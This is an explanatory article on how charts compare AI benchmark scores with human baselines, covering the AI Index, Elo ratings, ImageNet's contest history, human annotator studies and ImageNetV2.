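# Comparing AI progress since 2012 on ImageNet, chess, Go and language benchmarks

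## What the charts of AI against human performance show

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mostly with standard tests called benchmarks, such as labeling photographs, answering exam questions or repairing faulty programs. They have often given the same tests to people. A popular kind of chart shows the best AI score rising from year to year and a horizontal line marking the human score, so readers can look for the point where the curve crosses the line. Chess and Go players, human or machine, are rated by their results against each other rather than by a count of right answers.

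The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a chart of AI performance from 2012 to 2025. It has one curve for each of eleven benchmarks, and each point shows the year's best AI score as a percentage of the human score on the same benchmark. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 120 percent, with a line at 100 percent labelled "Human baseline". On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, the best system completed 66.3 percent of the tasks and people completed 72.35 percent, so the system is at about 92 percent on the chart.

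| Label on the chart | Benchmark | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ImageNet (top-5) | Name the main object in a photograph, with five guesses |
| Visual reasoning | VQA | Answer questions about a picture |
| English language understanding | SuperGLUE | Complete a set of varied language tasks |
| Medium-level reading comprehension | SQuAD 2.0 | Answer questions from a passage, or recognise that it holds no answer |
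| Multitask language understanding | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects |
| Competition-level mathematics | MATH | Solve contest problems |
| PhD-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| Multimodal understanding and reasoning | MMMU | Answer college-level questions that combine text with images |
| Agent multimodal computer use | OSWorld | Carry out tasks on a real computer |
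| Mathematical reasoning | AIME | Solve problems from an American school competition |
| Autonomous software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real software |

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter that contains the chart, reports that the best systems were at or above the human line on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. Since the previous edition, systems had also reached or approached the line on GPQA Diamond, MMMU and AIME, but they were still below it on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. The 2025 chart had eight curves, which Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* lists. The 2026 chart adds AIME, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, so both of the curves reported as still below the human line are new.

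### Where the charts come from

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) opens with an older, related chart of progress on popular benchmarks. It sets each benchmark's first result at −1 and the human result at 0, so every curve starts at the same level and any score above zero is better than human. The chart illustrated a complaint that machine-learning models once took decades to pass the human result but took only a few years on newer benchmarks.

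Kiela and colleagues blamed the benchmarks, and did not conclude that the models understood language as people do. Systems that beat people "according to the narrow criteria used to define human performance" still failed on simple examples. Models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, in about a year, though its creators had thought it beyond the methods of the day. The paper's remedy was a website where people write questions that fool the current best model, so that the test gets harder as the models improve. In a 2022 feature in *Science*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Computers Ace IQ Tests But Still Make Dumb Mistakes*, Kiela said that "Benchmarks made it look like our models were already better than humans," but that everyone in the field knew otherwise.

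The figure spread anyway, and in 2023 Kiela and three co-authors published an update, *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI. They called their earlier plot "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most likely continuation of a scene, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen for their difficulty. They also explained that each curve starts at the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

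Our World in Data, an online publisher of charts on long-run global trends, then took over the data. Its current version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), multiplies the scale by a hundred, so that curves run from −100 to 0. It also renames the benchmarks: GLUE becomes "Language understanding", BIG-Bench Hard becomes "Complex reasoning", and HellaSwag becomes "Predictive reasoning". The new names are easier for lay readers to understand, but they present a score on one set of questions as a measure of an ability. The data run from 1998 to 2023. Our World in Data last updated them in April 2024 and expects to do so again in January 2027, so for someone reading the chart in late 2026, the newest results are three years old.

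### Who uses them, and for what

The charts reach a wide audience. The World Economic Forum (2024) reprinted the Our World in Data chart to illustrate "rapid acceleration". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment written for policymakers, combined the 2021 data with newer results on MMLU, GPQA and other tests. Researchers also reprint the report's figure. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), for example, uses it to show how quickly benchmarks stop being useful.

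Readers usually take one of two claims from such a chart. The first is that AI has reached or passed human ability. In 2024, *Nature* reported on an AI Index release under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" and included a graph as support. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024) that the claim was based on performance on particular benchmarks and that readers should treat it with considerable skepticism.

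The other claim, which led Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), is that AI "masters new benchmarks faster than ever". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models have rapidly passed expert scores. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases at greater length in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They find that systems that overtake experts have repeatedly climbed from well below the expert score in one or two years. They give more weight to results that outsiders graded, such as those from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, than to results that companies reported about their own products.

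People who publish these charts often put the caveats in the notes. In Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), Max Roser writes in the main text that AI systems now beat humans in tests in all the domains shown. He cautions in an endnote that the apparent speed-up depends partly on when researchers began to compare machines with people. Progress in language understanding would look slower if they had started testing it much earlier. In a second endnote, he says that the same systems can fail in surprising ways outside the tests. These caveats don't make the curves wrong, but they do make a steep curve weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, and passing human performance weaker evidence of general ability.

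### Benchmarks, baselines and crossing dates

A *benchmark* is a fixed task, with a test set and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that the tasks should represent real-world usage. Many benchmarks don't, so this is better treated as a goal than as part of the definition.

The *test set* is the collection of questions, images or positions on which a system is scored, and the *scoring rule* turns the system's answers into a number. In SWE-bench Verified, the test set consists of reported faults in real software. The system receives the code and the report and must repair the fault. An automated grader accepts or rejects each repair, and the score is the percentage of faults repaired. If either the faults or the grader changed, the new scores would not belong on the old curve.

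The *human baseline* is the score attributed to people on a benchmark, shown on charts as the "human" line. It may come from a few people or many, from experts or paid volunteers, and sometimes from a different set of questions than the AI answered.

The *crossing date* is the date when the best AI score first passes the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, the AI Index puts the baseline at 81.2 percent, and OpenAI's o3 was the first model to exceed it, scoring 87.7 percent in late 2024. The crossing date depends as much on the choice of human baseline as on the AI scores. On MMMU, the Index uses the best human expert's score of 88.6 percent as the baseline, and the leading model had not passed it as of February 2026, with 88.2 percent. If the baseline were 85 percent, the crossing date would have been in 2025, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.5 percent in November of that year.

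### Elo ratings

Chess and Go have no answer key, so a player's strength has to come from results against other players. The usual measure is the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. It rests on a formula for the expected score of player A against player B:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Here Ra and Rb are the two ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, and E is the average score that A should get over many games. Equal ratings give an E of 0.50, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Over a hundred games, a score of 0.76 could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

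Rating bodies also use the formula to calculate ratings from results. In the classic procedure, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result and K is a constant that the rating body chooses. With K at 20, a player who draws against someone rated 200 points lower loses about 5 points, since 20 × (0.50 − 0.76) = −5.2.

Only the difference between the two ratings enters the formula. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary and a percentage of a rating has no meaning. The AI Index nevertheless uses percentages to compare ratings from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, and Stanford HAI describes the gap of 39 points as 2.7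 percent. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same gap would be 8.4 percent. A 39-point lead gives the American model an expected score of 0.56, slightly better than an even contest. The gap of 174 points between the best closed and best open model in May 2023, which the Index gives as 15.2 percent, corresponds to an expected score of 0.73.

The arbitrary zero matters even more when comparing ratings from different *rating pools*, groups of players whose games against one another determine a list of ratings. Suppose that the best human in one pool has 2,800 points and the best program in another has 3,400, and that the programs have only ever played programs. The 600-point gap can't be used to predict who would win, because subtracting 1,000 from every program's rating would put the best program at 2,400 without changing the predictions for games between programs.

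Games between programs and humans put both pools of ratings on one scale. If a program scores 0.76 in a long match against a human rated 2,700, the formula places it 200 points higher, at 2,900 on the human scale, and every other program's rating shifts by the same amount as that program's. A short match gives only a rough estimate of the shift, and without any games between the pools, the shift can't be estimated. People vote in Arena but don't compete, so a chart of its ratings can't include a line for human performance.

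### Four questions to ask of a comparison

Two tests with the same format can give very different results. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kiela and colleagues report that models with over 90 percent accuracy on two standard test sets for this task could not exceed 50 percent on later rounds of a third. The third set overstates the models' weakness because people wrote its items to fool them. Even so, a line showing human performance on one of these sets would not apply to the others.

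Benchmark scores depend on how answers are graded and how the model takes the test. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked software maintainers, who decide what enters a project, to judge repairs that AI systems had written for SWE-bench. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's score, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68 percent of the reference repairs). Contextual AI attributes the slightly gentler slopes of its newer curves to a switch from training a model for each benchmark to giving a general model a few solved examples or none.

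The human baseline, and how it is described, varies between reports. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the people who set it as average test subjects, while the full report, with much the same selection of benchmarks, described them as "often experts". For GPQA, Margondai and colleagues cite an expert score of 65 percent, or 74 after discounting mistakes that the experts themselves identified, while the AI Index uses 81.2 for the Diamond subset. A model scoring 78 percent would therefore be above or below the expert baseline depending on the chart. Expert scores can also be low. AISI gives baselines of 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology, from people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience.

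The AI Index states that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60 percent in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. Later in the same chapter, the leading model solves 76.8 percent of the problems. These results are consistent if the earlier figures are measured as a share of a human score near 80 percent, but the Index's appendix entry on benchmarks lists no human scores, so readers cannot check. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a trade-press summary, repeats the rise from 60 percent to near 100 without mentioning a human baseline. Its readers could reasonably conclude that AI now repairs almost every fault in the test, although the best system in the Index's results table left nearly a quarter of them unrepaired.

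## ImageNet error rates and the changes behind the curve

The image-recognition curve on charts like the AI Index's comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, on part of the collection. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in the first year to 2.25 percent in the last. Most of that fall is progress on a constant test, but the first two years used different classes, and results from after 2017 usually follow a different scoring rule.

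### How the contest worked

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. They also received a validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs to check their systems during development. The organisers collected new photographs for the test set, 150,000 in 2010 and 100,000 from 2011 onwards. They kept the test labels hidden, though they released the 2010 labels after that year's contest. Entrants sent their systems' answers to a server, which calculated the score.

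Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the photographs. For each class, they saw a definition and candidate photographs, and voted on whether each photograph contained the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test photographs, they found five wrong labels. But the voting only confirmed that a photograph contained the labelled object, such as a strawberry, and did not record other objects in the picture, such as an apple.

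That gap is the reason for the five guesses. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each photograph has a single official label. A system with only one guess might answer "apple" for a photograph with the official label "strawberry" and lose the point, although both fruits are there. The organisers therefore accepted up to five labels per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the share of photographs without a match:

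top-5 error = (photographs where none of the five guesses is the official label) / (all test photographs)

An error rate of 2.251 percent on 100,000 photographs means 2,251 misses. Five random guesses per photograph would give an error rate of 99.5 percent, and one entry in 2014 had that score.

Five guesses also help a system that can't tell similar classes apart. From 2012 the classes included 120 breeds of dog, so a system that recognised a dog but not its breed could list five breeds. In the early years the organisers also calculated the top-1 error, which counts only the system's best guess, and a score that penalised confusing two breeds less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the top-5 error. The order is enough to pick a winner, but a chart of progress also depends on the size of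 the gaps between entries, which differs between the three scores.

### The winning scores

The table gives each year's best entry among those trained only on the photographs provided. The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues. The 2015 figure is from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), and the last two are from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and Sun, 2017).

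| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Share of the previous year's error removed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2 | – | 150,000 photographs |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 | 9% | 321 new classes; 100,000 photographs |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.42 | 36% | 90 more new classes |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74 | 29% | Same as 2012 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.66 | 43% | Same as 2012 |
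| 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.57 | 46% | 1,000 classes, hidden labels |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 16% | 1,000 classes, hidden labels |
| 2017 | Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.25 | 25% | 1,000 classes, hidden labels |

The Toronto team won in 2012 with AlexNet, a large convolutional neural network. Such networks learn which visual features to look for from the training photographs, whereas earlier entries relied mainly on features that researchers had designed by hand. The vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks in 2013. The error rate fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, by far the largest absolute fall. The largest relative fall came in 2015, when the winner made 46 percent fewer errors than the previous year's winner. On a chart with a linear axis, 2012 looks like the turning point and the years after 2015 look almost flat, while a logarithmic axis would show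 continued steep falls. The 2015 winner was also the first with an error rate below 5.1 percent, which charts usually show as the human level.

Chance in the selection of test photographs can't explain the fall in error rates. To measure its effect, Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test photographs, with replacement, and rescored each entry on each sample. For Google's 2014 entry, 99.9 percent of the resulting error rates were between 6.40 and 6.92 percent. The runner-up's range was 7.05 to 7.60 percent, so even the gap between first and second place was too large to be due to the selection of photographs.

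By 2016 the leading teams were much closer together. A similar approximate calculation gives a range of 2.81 to 3.17 percent for that year's winner. The best entries of two other teams fall within that range, at 3.03 and 3.04 percent in ImageNet's official results. First and second place were 0.04 points apart, or 40 photographs out of 100,000. The test was starting to saturate, at least as a way to rank the best teams in a single year, although the 2017 winner still scored clearly better than all of them.

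Most of the later winners were also ensembles, groups of networks whose outputs the team combined. Microsoft's 3.57 percent came from an ensemble of ResNets. The largest single ResNet, ResNet-152, has a top-5 error of 6.7 percent in its basic form, according to the figures that Hu and colleagues reprint. That is about the same as the 2014 winner's score. A chart that mixes contest entries with single networks could therefore show either no progress between 2014 and 2015 or a near halving of the error, depending on which 2015 figure it uses.

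### New classes and extra training data

In 2011 the organisers added a second task, marking where the object was in the photograph. Some classes, such as "New Zealand beach", were unsuitable for this, and the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Only 639 classes were used every year from 2010 to 2014, so the organisers had replaced more than a third of the original classes by 2012.

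Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless treat the results as comparable across all years, because the number of classes and the approximate number of training photographs stayed the same. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the organisers' presentation of the final results, shows all eight years in one bar chart. *Deep Residual Learning* (He and colleagues, 2015), the Microsoft team's slides, similarly uses a single chart, with error rates running from 28.2% to 3.57%.

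Two sets with the same number of classes can differ in difficulty. When Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014 for each class, accuracy was 100 percent on 121 classes but as low as 59 percent on the hardest. The difficult classes included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. If the 321 classes introduced in 2011 had an average error 10 points lower than those they replaced, the overall error would have fallen by 3.2 points without any improvement in the systems. The actual fall from 2010 to 2011 was 2.4 points, so it is weak evidence of progress.

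The fall in 2012 is much better supported, because other teams took the same test that year. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2 percent, almost 10 points above AlexNet's. Xerox's research centre, which won in 2011 with an error of 25.8 percent, entered again and had 27.1 percent. The older methods did no better on the 2012 test than on the 2011 test, so an easier test is unlikely to explain AlexNet's result.

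The test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, while the winning error rate fell by a factor of about 2.5. Park and colleagues report a total of 1,431,167 photographs for training, validation and testing in 2017, the same as in 2012. Starting a chart in 2012 would be cautious and would leave out very little of the curve.

Training data is another reason error rates can be hard to compare. The Toronto team also submitted a version of its system trained on additional photographs from the wider ImageNet collection. That version had an error rate of 15.3 percent instead of 16.4. A chart that used 15.3 for 2012 and Clarifai's 11.7 for 2013 would show a fall of 3.6 points, when the like-for-like fall was 4.7.

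The benefit a single team got from outside data shrank over the years. Outside data lowered Clarifai's error from 11.7 to 11.2 percent in 2013, and NUS-Qihoo's from 2.74 to 2.71 percent in ImageNet's official 2017 results. NUS-Qihoo had the best outside-data result that year, but the overall winner reached 2.25 percent using only the photographs provided. Extra data therefore helped less in the contest than one might expect, though most of these additions were small by later standards. NUS-Qihoo, for example, added photographs from 5,000 ImageNet classes and about 33,000 photographs it had collected itself.

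### Too many tries at the hidden test

Hidden labels protect a test only if entrants can't keep resubmitting until they get a good score. ImageNet's server stayed open between contests, with a limit of two submissions a week. In May 2015, ImageNet announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get around this limit (ImageNet, 2015).

A second notice two weeks later identified a team from the Chinese company Baidu. According to ImageNet (2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. It made more than 40 in one five-day period in March. The organisers declared the team's results not directly comparable with those of others and asked Baidu not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to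 its paper. Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Baidu then dismissed the team's lead scientist.

The organisers gave two reasons why the extra submissions mattered. A team can submit many slightly different versions of a system and report the one that scored best by luck. It can also use the test scores to decide what to work on next, so its research gradually adapts to the test photographs.

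To estimate the effect of luck, suppose that a team submits 200 equally good versions of a system with a true error of 5 percent. On 100,000 photographs, chance typically shifts the measured error by about 0.07 points, so the lowest of 200 independent results would be about 0.2 points below the true error. The real advantage would be smaller, because similar versions make mostly the same mistakes. A difference of 0.2 points would be too small to see on a curve that fell by 26 points, but it is five times the gap between the first and second teams in 2016. The second kind of advantage has no similarly simple limit, because each round of testing can influence the next design.

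### From top-5 error to top-1 accuracy

The contest ended in 2017, and ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced a workshop to mark the last competition. Researchers kept using the 1,000 classes, but they now usually report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels are public. Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024), a chart of the best image-labelling systems, also uses this measure. Its data come from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from research papers.

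The newer score is attractive partly because it leaves more room for improvement. *StableTTA* (2026) lists both scores for many standard networks. Between the "Small" and "Large" versions of a design called ConvNeXt, top-1 accuracy rises from 83.6 to 84.4 percent, while top-5 accuracy rises only from 96.7 to 97.0.

No fixed formula converts one score into the other. The table below combines figures from *StableTTA* with Hu and colleagues' figures for ResNet-152, all for single networks.

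| Network | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Top-1 error divided by top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 15.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

As networks improve, top-5 error shrinks faster than top-1 error, so multiplying the old contests' top-5 scores by a single number would not convert all of them accurately to top-1. The two measures can also rank networks differently. The base version of ConvNeXt is slightly ahead of EfficientNet-B6 on top-1 accuracy (84.06 to 84.01 percent) but slightly behind on top-5 (96.87 to 96.92 percent).

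Joining the top-5 and top-1 series would falsely show image recognition getting worse. The 2017 winner had a top-5 error of 2.25 percent, which is a top-5 accuracy of 97.75 percent, while a leading model in February 2026 had a top-1 accuracy of 89.3 percent. A chart with both on one line would show a drop of more than 8 points in nine years.

Even with the same scoring rule, the series would not match, because the validation set's labels are public. Anyone can test on it as often as they like, which ImageNet's limit on submissions was meant to prevent. Contest teams could legitimately tune their systems on the validation photographs because the final score came from a hidden test set. In 2016, one team entered the same ensemble with and without a version of this tuning, and the entry it described as "tuned on val" did better on the hidden test by 0.09 points. The validation set now provides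 the final score, so there is no separate test to measure how much of such a gain would carry over to other photographs.

Newer models have also often trained on far more data than the contest provided, so the best current result depends on how a model was trained. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports the 89.3 percent above as a record for linear probing, in which researchers leave a trained network unchanged and train only a simple final layer on ImageNet's photographs. The network had already trained on two large outside collections. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0 percent for a network that trained only on the contest's 1.28 million photographs, against 85.4 percent for the previous best network of its type. Neither record covers models that researchers first train on outside data and then adjust in full to ImageNet.

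Accuracy also depends on how a model is tested. *StableTTA* raises AlexNet's top-1 accuracy from 56.5 to 89.3 percent with a test-time method that requires no retraining. Taken at face value, that result puts a 2012 network design level with the 2026 linear-probing record. Scores obtained with such methods need a separate curve, since most other results on the benchmark come from models without them.

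### New photographs from the same recipe

After years of work on the same photographs, researchers might have built systems that do better on those photographs than on similar ones. Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this in 2019 by building a replacement validation set, ImageNetV2. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), the new photographs also came from Flickr, with similar upload dates, and Mechanical Turk workers checked them under the same instructions. Recht's team also matched the two sets on selection frequency, the proportion of workers who agreed that a label fitted a photograph.

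Top-1 accuracy was nevertheless 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs. The models stayed in largely the same order, so comparisons between them still held even though their scores fell. This drop is large compared with the progress on the benchmark. If it applied to ConvNeXt-Large, the network's accuracy would fall from 84.4 percent to between 70 and 73 percent, below the 77.0 percent that the much older ResNet-152 achieves on the original photographs. The date at which top-1 accuracy passes a fixed threshold could therefore shift by years with a new set of photographs, unless people also took the new test and the threshold was adjusted to match their results.

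If repeated use of the old photographs had led some teams to adapt their models to them much more closely than others did, those models should have fallen in the ranking on the new set. The preserved order is evidence against this, but all the models could still have adapted to a similar degree.

Recht's team thought that the new photographs were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues later traced much of the drop to the matching procedure. Only a limited number of workers judged each photograph, so its measured selection frequency is partly luck, and two sets with matching measurements can still differ in how clearly their photographs show the labelled object. After they corrected for this, 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

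Anzaku and colleagues point to photographs with several valid labels. They rescored 315 models, allowing one guess for each valid label a photograph had. This made the gap between the old and new sets much smaller, and they conclude that a substantial part of the drop in accuracy is an effect of single-label scoring. They also pasted cut-out objects onto black backgrounds, so that a model could not guess one object from the scene around another. Models trained with one label per photograph still recognised several objects at once to a notable degree, which supports the idea that many of their supposed errors on real photographs are correct labels for another object in the picture.

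The paper attributes the drop to a higher share of multi-label photographs in ImageNetV2, but how much of the drop this explains is less certain. It cites earlier estimates by Shankar and colleagues that 30.0 percent of photographs in the old set and 34.4 percent in the new one are multi-label. If those estimates are right, the additional multi-label photographs make up 4.4 percent of the set. They could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points, and only if models failed on all of them and would have been right on every photograph they replaced. Each estimate comes from a sample of 1,000 photographs, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 8.5 points, which is still less than the 11-point drop. Multi-label photographs could explain most of the drop only if models also do worse on those in the new set than on those in the old one, or if Shankar and colleagues missed many valid labels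 in their samples.

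## The human figure for ImageNet and the corrected labels

The human baseline on most ImageNet charts, a top-5 error of 5.1 percent, comes from one person who labelled 1,500 photographs in 2014. A second person in the same study had an error of 12.0 percent. Later studies tested more people and corrected the labels. Under their scoring rule, the best person outscored the best model until at least 2020.

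### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. The list placed related classes close together, and annotators could search it. Annotators had five guesses per photograph, as in the contest. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, mostly because they overlooked classes they did not know were on the list. The team therefore relied on two "expert" annotators, who had practised with ImageNet's classes.

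The first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. Labelling took about a minute per photograph on average, or about 25 hours in total, but many photographs were quick and some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each. The annotator's guesses missed the official label on 76 photographs, which gives the 5.1 percent error rate. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the 2014 contest, missed it on 102 of the same photographs, or 6.8 percent.

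That difference is probably not luck. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.022, from a test that treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different photographs. The person and GoogLeNet labelled the same photographs, which allows a more precise comparison. Exactly one of them was right on 118 photographs, the person on 72 and GoogLeNet on 46. If each had been equally likely to be the one that was right, the person would have done at least this well only about one time in a hundred.

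The second annotator practised on 100 photographs, then labelled 258 and got 31 wrong, an error rate of 12.0 percent. GoogLeNet, the 2014 model, had an error rate of 5.8 percent on the same photographs. About half of the annotator's errors came from failing to spot the right class in the list. Only the first annotator, who had practised five times as much, beat the model.

Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet" and that the job involved learning a lot about dog breeds. The public version of his labelling page credits the 5.1 percent to "our best annotators", but the paper reports it for a single annotator.

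### What the person and the model got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues sorted the errors on the 1,500 photographs by cause. The table leaves out some rarer causes, and a dash marks a cause that the paper discusses only for people.

| Cause of error | Person (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Annotator unaware of the class | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the class | 4 | – |
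| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered with a filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other depiction | 0 | 6 |

GoogLeNet missed objects such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, which people can often identify from the surroundings. The human annotator mostly confused animals that few people could name. Another 18 of the annotator's errors had little to do with vision, since the annotator usually saw that the label fitted once someone pointed out that the class was an option.

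According to the paper, specialists would probably make fewer of the animal errors, and more practice would probably reduce the unawareness errors. Removing only the 18 unawareness errors would lower the human error rate to 3.9 percent. Removing the animal errors as well would leave 30 errors, or 2.0 percent, which is lower than any winning score in the contest's history. No real annotator would avoid all of these errors, but the lowest rate people could achieve is clearly some way below 5.1 percent.

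### Three human figures and three crossing dates

The two annotators labelled 204 photographs in common. Both were right on 174, only the first on 19, only the second on 6, and neither on 5. If a photograph counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the error is 5 out of 204, or 2.4 percent. Russakovsky and colleagues call this combination an "optimistic" human annotator.

The study therefore gives three human baselines. The table compares each with the contest's winning errors, which are the same in every row. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals and account only for random variation in which photographs the annotators received.

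| Human baseline | Photographs | Top-5 error | Range | First winner with a lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% | 9–17% | 2013 (11.74%) |
| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% | 4.1–6.3% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Either annotator | 204 | 2.4% | 1.1–5.6% | 2017 (2.25%) |

With the same AI scores, the date when machines overtook people therefore moves by four years depending on which human figure is used. A chart using the second annotator's score would put it one year after AlexNet, while a chart using the combined figure would put it at the last contest.

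Only the middle date, 2015, is robust to sampling error. The winning error was 6.66 percent in 2014 and 3.57 percent in 2015, and the first annotator's whole range lies between them. The 2013 date could easily be 2014. The 2017 date is even less certain because it depends on five photographs. With four, the human error would have been 2.0 percent, which no winner beat, and with seven it would have been 3.4 percent, which would have moved the date to 2016. The annotators also thought two of the five had the wrong official label.

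Comparing a model with the combined figure would also be unfair, because two people with five guesses each can offer up to ten different labels, while every contest entry had only five.

Of the three figures, the first annotator's 5.1 percent is the most defensible baseline for one practised person, but two people are far too few to show how much practised people vary. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, which analyses when machines passed from weak to strong human performance, uses the same study.

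### The announcement of 2015

In February 2015, months before that year's contest, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent for a combination of six networks and described this as the first result to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet.

An error of 4.94 percent would be about 74 misses on 1,500 photographs, only two fewer than the annotator's 76. The result is well inside the annotator's range of 4.1 to 6.3 percent, so it couldn't show that the model was better than even this one person. The same Microsoft group's 3.57 percent later that year was much stronger evidence that a model could beat the annotator.

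The paper also says that beating the human figure on this dataset does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories, in cases that are trivial for people. Even with five guesses, the network missed 49 percent of the letter openers and 36 percent of the restaurants. Its advantage was in naming species and breeds. Most people can see that a komondor is a dog, but few know the breed.

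### Five people with one guess each

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five people and changed the scoring rule to multi-label accuracy, the share of photographs for which a single guess matches any label that reviewers accept as correct.

To find the acceptable labels, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 photographs. In this first review, 18.2 percent of the photographs from the original validation set had more than one correct label. Top-1 accuracy understated the models' multi-label accuracy by a median of 8.9 percentage points, and top-5 accuracy overstated it by 7.4.

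The five people, who also wrote the paper, trained much harder than the annotators of 2014. They practised on 3,000 photographs, wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes and had 100 example pictures per class while labelling. Each then labelled 1,000 photographs from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, the replacement set on which every model had scored lower. The whole task took a median of 36 hours.

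| Multi-label accuracy (%) | All classes, original | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects, original | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, the best model beat two of the five people and lost to three. Human D led the model by only 0.2 points, but Human E's lead had a p-value of 0.037 in a paired test. "Human level" could therefore mean from 91.9 to 97.3 percent, even among people who had trained together from the same guide.

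All five people beat the model on the 590 classes of objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms. The same pattern had appeared six years earlier, in 2014. The ten photographs that all five people mislabeled showed nine dogs and a monkey. Of the 27 that all 72 models mislabeled, 19 showed objects.

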